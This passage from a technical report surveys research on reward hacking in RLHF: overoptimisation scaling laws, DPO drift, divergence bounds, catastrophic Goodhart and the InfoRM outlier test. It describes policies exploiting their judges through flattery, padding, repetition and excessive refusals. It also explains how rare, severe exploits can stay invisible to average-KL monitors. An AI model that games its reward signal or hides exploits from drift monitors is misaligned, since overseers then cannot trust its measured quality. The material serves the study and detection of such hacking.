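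Retraining the judge during a run should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the total distance d into k equal rounds and training a new proxy for each, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Gold reward would then be higher by βd log k. Setting the slope to zero again puts the peak k times as far away in d, and k² times as far in KL. With four rounds, a policy could go sixteen times as far in KL before its gold reward fell. They did not test this calculation, and it must fail for very large k, but a KL threshold from a run with one fixed judge is a poor guide to a run where the judge is regularly replaced.

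KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimised. Best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting model already writes, and its KL grows roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimise. The two methods looked more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and reached a higher peak in gold reward.

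Even within one method, the averages can be misleading, as Gao and colleagues cautioned. If the starting model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the trained policy always uses "Sure", KL rises by 0.69 nats, but quality may not change. An exploit that appears on one prompt in a thousand, with a KL of 20 nats on that prompt, adds only 0.02 nats to the average KL.

### Why a KL penalty did not improve the curve

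Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve a policy's gold reward at a given KL. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL, so they compared the penalty to early stopping. If the penalty worked by keeping the policy where the judge is reliable, a penalised policy should have had a higher gold reward than an unpenalised one at the same KL.

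The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. A developer watching only the proxy would therefore have overestimated the quality of the penalised run more than that of an unpenalised one. PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

A low final KL in a penalised run is mildly reassuring to an auditor, because the policy has not moved far from its starting point. But true quality may already have peaked at an even lower KL, especially if the judge is weak.

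### Optimising preferences without a separate judge

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without first training a reward model. For each pair, it raises the policy's log-ratio against the reference model on the preferred response relative to the rejected one. This log-ratio, multiplied by a constant, acts as an implicit reward. Reward hacking in the usual sense is hard to define for DPO because the policy has no outside judge to exploit, but quality can still fall as training continues.

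In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven settings for how strongly the loss kept the policy close to the reference model. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's on 256 test prompts.

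For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With loose limits on KL, the best results came after only a quarter of the data, so overoptimisation began well before the policy had seen every example once. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends with a Gemma 2 model on a dataset about helpful and harmless replies.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d (the square root of KL), which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve in d but do not establish which formula is right.

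Model size mattered much more than in the 2022 experiment. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised. A plausible explanation is that in DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how much response length alone explained the variation in a policy's log-ratios. Length explained more in smaller models and in models held to a small KL. This is a problem for a detector based on KL, because a policy can stay close to its reference model and still have learned a crude preference for length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not remove overoptimisation.

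DPO policies can also drift towards responses that appear in no training pair. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison that favours the first over the second and another that favours the second over the first. The DPO loss only requires the policy to treat the first two responses equally. A policy can reach the minimum by dividing its probability between them, or by giving almost all of it to the third, which appears in neither comparison.

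Studies of these methods confirm that KL comparisons work best within a narrow family of methods. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that several losses trained on fixed preference data reached similar peaks at similar KL. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares training on a fixed set of responses with training on fresh responses from the current policy, using the IPO loss for both. On four datasets, win rates under a gold preference model rose and then fell as KL increased in both cases. Although only the source of the responses differed, training on fresh responses generally gave higher win rates at the same KL and always reached a higher peak.

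A judge's test accuracy is not enough to predict how well policies trained against it will perform. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested generative judges of creative writing, using a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold evaluator. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold evaluator more often than judges that answered directly. But when the judges supplied preferences for DPO on fresh responses, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings.

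With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the direct judge peaked at a gold rating of 961. The policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The judges were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a smaller follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive. Still, a developer who gave the reasoning judge a generous KL limit because of its better test accuracy would probably have made a mistake.

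### A law for preference data and KL together

Gao and colleagues varied both the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and beyond that more data gave higher gold rewards. But α and β did not change as cleanly with data as they did with proxy size, so the results gave no simple rule for adjusting a KL limit when a proxy had more training data.

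Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a rule. In their law, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest average KL the policy may have. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller limits the gain.

The theory treats possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so on average the data contain information about no more than 2pM relevant ones. The best of N independent normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which limits what any policy can gain from the data. A separate argument limits the gain from moving K nats away from a reference policy that knows nothing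 about the rewards. Together they give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when K and the amount of relevant data are large.

For example, with the invented values p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the data term is log 2,001, or 7.6 nats, and the ceiling is 3.9σ. Increasing the KL budget beyond 7.6 nats cannot raise the ceiling. Doubling the data adds 0.69 nats to the useful budget but raises the ceiling by only about 4%. The researchers therefore advise increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(pM).

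In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts from a fixed model and trained no policies. They then either applied best-of-n or reweighted the responses towards high proxy scores, which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each proxy, they took the highest gold reward at any level of optimisation and tested how it grew with M.

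The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels matched the gold scores exactly, and about 95% to 96% when the researchers added realistic noise. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, but plain log M fitted nearly as well. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation with exact labels, compared with 99.2% for its square root, and did very slightly better than the square root with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better. Log M only doubled over the whole range, from 6.4 to 12.6, which makes the two forms hard to separate.

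The new law predicts how a sensible KL limit should change as preference data grow, whereas the earlier curves had to be fitted to gold scores for each method and judge. It still gives no ready-made threshold, because nobody can read p directly from a dataset and the experiments tested how the peak grows with data, not whether log(pM) is the right point to stop training a policy.

The law also gives an upper limit on what the best use of KL could achieve, so it levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. A policy that has passed the recommended budget may have begun to exploit its judge, or some of its KL may come from changes that don't affect quality. The second explanation is especially likely in reinforcement learning, which used far more KL than best-of-n in the 2022 experiments. A budget derived from best-of-n could therefore flag many reinforcement-learning policies that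 are still improving.

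## What the mathematics says a divergence can and cannot reveal

The curves that Gao and colleagues measured depend on the judge and the training method. But some limits on what a divergence can reveal follow from its definition alone, so they hold for every judge.

### The least KL an exploit can cost

Suppose the reference model uses an exploit in a share p of its responses to a prompt, and the policy uses it in a share q. Sorting all responses into those with the exploit and those without splits the KL divergence into three parts:

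KL(π‖ρ) = k(q, p) + q · KL(among exploiting responses) + (1 − q) · KL(among the rest)

k(q, p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The last two terms compare how the models distribute probability within each group. Neither can be negative, so k(q, p) is the smallest KL that can produce the change in rate from p to q. A policy achieves this minimum if it multiplies the probability of every exploiting response by q/p and scales down all the others by the same factor.

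| Rate in reference model | Rate in policy | Least KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.37 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.65 |
| One in a million | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 6.8 |

A large change in behaviour can produce only a small KL divergence. If the reference model uses an exploit with probability p, a trained model can use it every time while diverging from the reference by no more than log(1/p). That is 13.8 nats even if the reference model used the exploit only once in a million responses.

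A harmless change of style can easily add more to the divergence than an exploit does. If training shifts word choice by 0.05 nats per token, a 500-token answer accumulates 25 nats. Adding the exploit that rises from 5% to 95% may bring the total to only 27.65. To notice the exploit from this total, an auditor would have to know in advance, to within about 10%, how much divergence the style shift alone should produce. Drawing more samples improves the estimate of the total but doesn't show how much of it comes from each change. An auditor who already knows what the exploit looks like can count how often it appears in both models, and the style shift then doesn't affect the comparison.

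The bound is more useful in reverse, because a low KL limits how common an exploit can be. If the reference model uses an exploit in 0.1% of responses, a policy at 1 nat can use it in at most 22%, and a policy at 0.1 nats in less than 4%. The same limits apply to average rates and average KL over many prompts. They are looser for exploits that the reference model already uses often. If it uses one in 5% of responses, a policy at 1 nat can use it in up to 56%. Once KL passes log(1/p), where p is the reference model's rate, the policy could use the exploit in every response. For a rate of 0.1%, that threshold is 6.9 nats.

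### Log-ratios after training with a KL penalty

Since the average mixes exploits with style, an auditor might look at the log-ratios of single responses instead. Training with a KL penalty creates a different problem there. For a given prompt x, the policy maximises the average of the judge's score r(x, y) minus β times the log-ratio, where β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

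π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) · exp[r(x, y)/β] over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest when the policy equals π*. At the optimum, therefore,

log[π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

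The log-ratio of a response is its score divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt. DPO uses the same identity in reverse, treating log-ratios as an implicit reward.

In the blue-sky example, the reference model gives the short answer with probability 0.8 and the fuller and flattering answers with probability 0.1 each. Suppose the judge scores the short answer 0 and the other two 2, although only the fuller answer deserves a 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the short answer 35% of the time and each of the others 32%. The fuller and flattering answers both have a log-ratio of 1.18. The log-ratio depends on the total score and not on whether the response deserves it, so ranking a prompt's responses by log-ratio only reproduces the judge's ranking.

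Comparing log-ratios across prompts is also difficult because the constant differs from prompt to prompt. On a prompt where every response scores 2, every log-ratio at the optimum is zero. An exploit that the reference model always used before training would not show up in the log-ratios.

Real policies stop short of this optimum, but the evidence on how far is indirect. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a small language model five times with the same judge, starting model and KL penalty, changing only the random seed. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 12% to 54% of comparisons. A KL-penalised objective has only one optimum, so the five policies cannot all have been close to it.

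Departures from the optimum could in principle help a detector, but the identity gives no reason to expect larger departures for exploits than for good answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy writes, so an exploit that it finds early may gain more probability than an equally high-scoring good answer that it rarely tries, but the reverse could happen just as easily.

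The reference model's probability for a response, ρ(y|x), adds information because the judge's score doesn't determine it. If two responses have the same score but the reference model would almost never write one of them, that one deserves more suspicion, since judges tend to make larger errors on text unlike their training data.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports an extreme case from a search for token strings that Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with a baseline of 0.33 for the chat model Llama 2. Llama 2 gave that string a log-probability of −1,340 over about 133 tokens, or roughly −10 per token, which is close to what choosing tokens at random from its vocabulary of 32,000 would give. A check on likelihood under the reference model would easily catch such a string.

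Reference likelihood is a reasonable test for exploits that look strange, but a poor one for fluent exploits. It would not flag the flattery in the example above, because the reference model writes that flattery as often as the fuller answer. It would also flag an unusually good answer that the reference model rarely produces.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Both problems so far concern policies whose KL is large enough to notice. Kwa and colleagues proved that proxy reward can also grow without limit while KL shrinks to zero. They called this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

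The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the judge's error. The result depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. Power laws such as t^−2 are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

The proof uses the cheapest way of making an exploit more common. Choose a high threshold t and let F(t) be the chance that the reference model's response scores above it. Now raise that chance to c/t, where c is any fixed number, and leave everything else in proportion. The average proxy reward rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of responses now scores at least t. The KL is at most about

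(c/t) · log[1/F(t)]

For a heavy-tailed distribution, log[1/F(t)] grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold t rises. Since c can be any number, the gain has no upper limit.

For example, let the chance of an error above t be t^−2 and set the threshold at a million. The reference model's error then exceeds the threshold once in 10^12 responses. A policy whose error exceeds it once in a thousand responses has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the reference model, but its average proxy reward is higher by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Raising the threshold to a billion and hacking once in 100,000 responses increases the minimum gain to 10,000 and reduces the KL to 0.0003 nats.

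Utility hardly changes. The other 99.9% of responses have the same distribution as before, and the rare ones score highly because of the judge's error. If utility is light-tailed, its average gain must go to zero as the KL divergence does.

No threshold on average KL would catch this policy. Each hacked response has a log-ratio of 20.7 nats, which is easy to see, but only if the auditor samples one. A sample of 100 responses contains no hacked responses about 90% of the time, and in that case the plain estimate of KL is −0.001. The auditor would need around 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of finding one. The jump in average proxy reward would be conspicuous, although a developer might mistake it for success.

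#### When errors have light tails

If the reward distribution has light tails, a small KL guarantees a small change in average reward. For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL of K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). At 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.2σ.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a more optimistic result. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The formula for π* helps explain why, because its factor exp[(V + X)/β] is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, training therefore raises average utility as much as it would with a perfect judge. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, for instance, the increase is 1/β.

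Independence is a strong assumption, and the researchers think that real judges violate it. They also point out that it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, utility follows a standard normal distribution and the judge is exact for every response whose utility lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, it makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly finds mediocre responses with lucky errors, and utility levels off instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the selection still favours the upper end of the range, but the argument is unaffected.)

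Independent, light-tailed errors cannot explain the drops in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the responses that judges overrate most may also tend to be bad.

Heavy-tailed error can also make selection by score fail when there is no KL penalty. If a developer accepts only responses that score above a threshold, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, raising the threshold eventually returns average utility to its starting level, because a very high score is then most likely to come from a very large error. The policy has moved far from the reference model by that point, so KL is high even though average utility has not improved.

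#### Do real judges have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues used each of two reward models, Starling and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters, to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2. The smaller model's scores on random strings looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the statistical tests were inconclusive about whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense. They gave more weight to the results on the Llama texts because Llama is a more realistic reference model than a random string generator.

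Sampling can only test part of the tail. Sixteen thousand texts reveal little about responses that occur once in a million, and the hack in the worked example occurred once in 10^12. The search for high-scoring strings was meant to find rarer responses. A policy that used the best string it found 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score, which is far from the catastrophic case. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a stronger search might find higher scores.

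The tests also measured scores, not errors, since nobody knows the true utility of these texts. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would normally make the score heavy-tailed too. The result is fairly reassuring about these two reward models but provides little evidence about other judges.

Even with a heavy-tailed judge, training might not find the catastrophic policies, which are only one family of high-scoring policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary penalised training would increase proxy reward and KL together. They are more worried about methods that hold KL at a fixed target. At a fixed KL, a policy can make its hacks more severe if it hacks less often or uses less of its KL on good answers. Once hacks supply most of the proxy reward, the policy loses less by giving up good answers. This is an informal argument about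 a toy model, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't be reassured by a KL that the training algorithm was set to maintain.

One remedy is to cap the judge's score. This removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new flaw where very large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses.

#### Penalties that react to rare, extreme changes

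Another remedy is to replace KL. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

D_α(π‖ρ) = [1/(α − 1)] · log of the average of (π/ρ)^(α − 1) over the policy's responses

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL as α approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example with a threshold of a million, the hacked responses are a billion times more likely than before and make up 0.1% of the policy's output, so the probability ratio averages about a million over that output. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is therefore 13.8 nats, compared with a KL of 0.02.

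Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits proxy reward when the chance of an error above t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). The theorem covers heavy tails with θ below 1, but not the still heavier tails of power laws such as t^−2. They also proved that proxy reward under best-of-n sampling grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ). For n = 1,000, (log n)^(1/θ) is 2.6 when θ = 2, as for a normal distribution, and 48 when θ = ½. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that exploited particular tokens, higher-order penalties reduced extreme scores and kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

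### Chi-squared divergence and correlated proxies

A penalty that reacts strongly to rare behaviour can also give a guarantee about true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues derived such a guarantee from a new definition of reward hacking. They wanted the definition to exclude judges that were never reasonable. Training a policy on the negative of the true reward, for example, would lower quality, but few people would call it reward hacking.

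They therefore require the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation, c, over the states and actions that a base policy (here, the reference model) visits. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it excludes a policy that has passed the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve but still earns more true reward than its starting model.

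A judge can meet the condition by being accurate on the base policy's responses. If its mean squared error on those responses is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 0.8. The condition doesn't limit the judge's error on responses that the base policy never writes.

#### Deriving the bound

The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit:

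χ²(μ_π‖μ_ρ) = average of (μ_π/μ_ρ − 1) over the policy's states and actions

This is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals log(1 + χ²).

Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Call the rescaled proxy P and the rescaled true reward T, and consider the difference P − cT. Under the base policy, it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + c² − 2c² = 1 − c². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can change the average of any quantity by at most the square root of its variance times χ². So, under the new policy,

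average P − c · average T ≤ √[(1 − c²) · χ²]

Rearranging gives the bound, where G is the average of P, meaning the proxy gain in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/c) · (G − √[(1 − c²) · χ²])

With c = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.44, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.35 standard deviations. With the same c and gain but χ² = 4, the true reward may have fallen, but by at most 0.25 standard deviations. Both bounds hold only if the base policy gives nonzero probability to everything the trained policy does.

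Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tightened the bound by calculating the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. Their version is

true gain ≥ cG − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − G²)

The G² term removes the part of the drift explained by a move towards higher proxy reward, because the correlation already fixes that part's effect on true reward. Only the remaining drift can hide damage. The guarantee improves from 0.35 to 0.40 in the first example and from −0.25 to −0.24 in the second. Liu and colleagues also trained policies to do well under the worst possible reward. In all five environments they tested, these policies had higher worst-case returns than policies trained with the original penalty.

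#### Why action-level divergence gives no such guarantee

As the cliff-road example showed, a small change in actions can greatly change where a policy goes. Laidlaw and colleagues extended this to correlated proxies and to every f-divergence, a class of measures that includes KL and chi-squared. They proved that, for any scaling of the penalty, there is a problem in which a policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

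Their construction has a good state from which the agent can move permanently to a bad one. The proxy swaps the values of these two states but agrees with the true reward in two other states, so the overall correlation is still positive. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.99 and the base policy has a 1% chance per step of moving to the bad state. A new policy doubles this to 2%. The KL between the action distributions in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but the share of discounted time in the bad state rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. Proxy reward rises by 0.083 standard deviations and true reward falls by the same amount.

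As the discount factor approaches 1 and the transition rates fall correspondingly, the action divergence approaches zero but the loss does not. The chi-squared divergence over visited states and actions is 0.028 in this example. The bound therefore gives a penalty of √(0.75 × 0.028), or about 0.14, which is larger than the proxy gain, so the new policy correctly appears worse than the base policy.

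The two kinds of divergence coincide in ordinary single-turn training of a language model, so the remaining choice there is between KL and chi-squared. KL adds up log-ratios, so doubling a response's log-ratio doubles its contribution each time the model gives that response. Chi-squared uses the ratio itself, which grows exponentially with the log-ratio.

### Experiments with chi-squared penalties

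Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings where training on the proxy alone caused reward hacking. They tried each kind of penalty at several strengths, with five random seeds per strength. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength; higher is better. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
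|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

For insulin dosing, almost all of the improvement came from comparing visited states instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In the tomato grid, the switch to chi-squared accounted for most of the improvement. In the COVID simulator, however, a KL penalty on states alone reached −10.24, the best result for any penalty there, including chi-squared.

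The experiment closest to the subject of this report used a language model as the policy, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters fine-tuned on demonstrations. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the judge, and one with 8 billion supplied the gold reward. Without a penalty, gold reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty instead raised it from 16.37 to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.27 standard deviation across KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared leads to better policies.

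The evidence is stronger that chi-squared was easier to use. With chi-squared, five of the nine penalty strengths tested gave a median gold reward above the starting model's, compared with two of nine for KL. Chi-squared was also more consistent across the five seeds. GPT-4o mini, acting as a separate judge, preferred the chi-squared policies to the starting model in 52% to 54% of comparisons. The range for KL was 12% to 54%, because one of the five runs hacked the reward. Both results matter to a developer without a gold reward, who cannot pick the best strength or discard the bad run.

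Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers implemented the KL penalty. They added Schulman's k3 formula, evaluated on sampled responses, to the training loss. The formula's average equals KL(π‖ρ). But if the code differentiates it with the samples held fixed, as is usual for a loss term, the average gradient is that of the forward KL, KL(ρ‖π), which penalises new behaviour only weakly. By the same calculation, the chi-squared formula gives the gradient of the forward KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. The experiment may therefore have compared chi-squared with a weaker penalty than the one in common use.

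These experiments tested chi-squared as a penalty. As a detector, it handles harmless drift even worse than KL does. For small changes that resemble a shift in a normal distribution, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is twice the KL. The 25-nat style shift from the start of this section would then have a Rényi divergence of 50 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 5 × 10^21. With a correlation of 0.8, the bound would guarantee only that true reward had not fallen by more than about 50 billion standard deviations. The bound can therefore certify a policy that has barely moved, but a large chi-squared is no evidence that the policy is worse.

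The guarantee also does not ensure that a good policy will look better than a hack. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems in which their bound never rises above zero even though a better policy exists. In those problems, the penalty would prevent a loss by keeping the policy unchanged.

The grid-world tests in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* suggest that this can happen in practice. With the square root of chi-squared as the distance, only 23 of 80 cases had any penalty strength at which the improved policy ranked first, and one of the four worlds had no such cases.

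## Measuring drift inside the reward model: InfoRM and its outlier test

KL counts every change in wording, so a harmless change of style can hide an exploit. Measuring drift inside the reward model may work better. The reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and computes the score from that list. If the list kept only what affects human preferences, a change of style would hardly move a response in this hidden space, while an exploit might still move it a long way. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model based on this idea, called InfoRM, and a statistical test for reward hacking.

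### Training a compact representation

Miao and colleagues regard a reward model's reliance on incidental features, such as length, as a main cause of reward hacking. Their remedy is the information bottleneck, a method that makes the model pay for the information it stores. Let X be the text of the responses, Y the label that records which one people preferred, and S the hidden representation. The aim is to maximise

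I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term is high when the representation predicts the preference. The second is high when the representation contains further details of the text, and β sets the price of those details. (It is not the strength of a KL penalty here.)

Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so InfoRM optimises a bound. For each response, an encoder produces a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of 128 or 256 coordinates. The model draws a random value for each coordinate from the corresponding normal distribution, and a small network turns these values into a score. Training then minimises

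−log σ(r₁ − r₂) + β · (KL₁ + KL₂)

The first term is the usual loss for a preferred response with score r₁ and a rejected one with score r₂. KL₁ and KL₂ measure how far the distribution of each response's coordinates is from a standard normal distribution. A coordinate with mean m and standard deviation s contributes ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

A coordinate with m = 0 and s = 1 for every response incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. To tell two kinds of response apart, the encoder could use m = 1 for one kind and m = −1 for the other, with s = 0.5 for both. The penalty is then 0.82 nats per response. At β = 0.1, the setting that worked best in the researchers' tests, this adds 0.16 to the loss for a pair of responses. Encoding the distinction lowers the total loss only if it reduces the preference loss by more than 0.16.

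InfoRM's compression penalty removes details that don't help predict the labels, but it doesn't distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If labellers tended to choose longer answers, length would help predict their choices, and training would favour keeping it. Even so, policies trained against InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than policies trained against an ordinary reward model. InfoRM was also 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points more accurate on four benchmarks unlike its training data, and about equally accurate on data similar to it.

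### From distance to an outlier test

The starting model supplies the reference. An auditor passes a set of its responses through InfoRM and calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response with representation v is

D(v) = √[(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)]

This measures distance in units of the starting model's own variation and takes account of correlations between coordinates.

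Suppose there are two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The starting model's responses then lie mostly along a rising diagonal. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the mean by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The second is larger because the starting model often writes responses in which both coordinates are high, but almost never writes one in which the first is high and the second is low.

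If the starting model's representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. This gives each response a p-value, the chance that a response from the starting model would be at least as far from the mean. With two coordinates, the p-value is exp(−D²/2), or 0.11 for the first point and about 2 in a billion for the second. The test flags a response when its p-value is below 0.01, which in two dimensions means a distance above 3.03.

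The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP, is the share of the policy's responses that the test flags. If it flags 30 responses out of 500, the MOP is 6%. The starting model should have a MOP of about 1%.

### Hacked responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made the starting models by fine-tuning each on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained policies with PPO on roughly equal numbers of prompts from each dataset.

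GPT-4 labeled the trained policies' responses as hacked or not. Its instructions listed three signs of hacking: severe repetition, refusing a harmless question out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. In one printed example, a reply about soil for cacti answers the question, wishes the reader luck and then drifts into instructions for moving a succulent outdoors.

In all four models and on all 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay well outside the starting model's cluster in InfoRM's hidden space, while the policies' other responses stayed close to it. The choice of distance mattered, since for Llama 2 on one dataset, neither Euclidean nor cosine distance in the same space clearly separated the hacked responses. The evidence for separation is a set of plots, with no false positive rate or AUROC, so it shows a strong association but not how accurate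 a 1% threshold would be.

The researchers also tracked MOP during training, on all 15 datasets for Llama 2 and on three for the other models. For policies trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for these policies over the starting model declined late in training. This timing is weak evidence by itself, since almost any measure of drift grows as training continues.

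Results from different training settings are more informative. When β, the weight on the information penalty, was below 0.1, MOP rose late in training. At 0.1 or above, it stayed low. GPT-4's ratings of the final policies were also best at 0.1. An auditor using only MOP would therefore have rejected the lower settings, but could not have told when β was too high.

The researchers used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama 2 against an ordinary reward model. On two datasets, the resulting policy had a higher win rate than one from a full run, and also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, so a run stopped at a well-chosen KL would be a more direct comparison. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that MOP can help pick a stopping point, but not that it picks a better one than KL would.

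### Distance as a replacement for the KL penalty

Miao and colleagues also use this distance as a penalty, subtracting γ·D from each response's score, where γ sets the strength. They call this IBL regularisation. They trained one policy with IBL and another with a KL penalty, both with InfoRM as the judge. GPT-4 then chose between the two policies' responses, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives IBL's win and loss percentages; the rest were ties.

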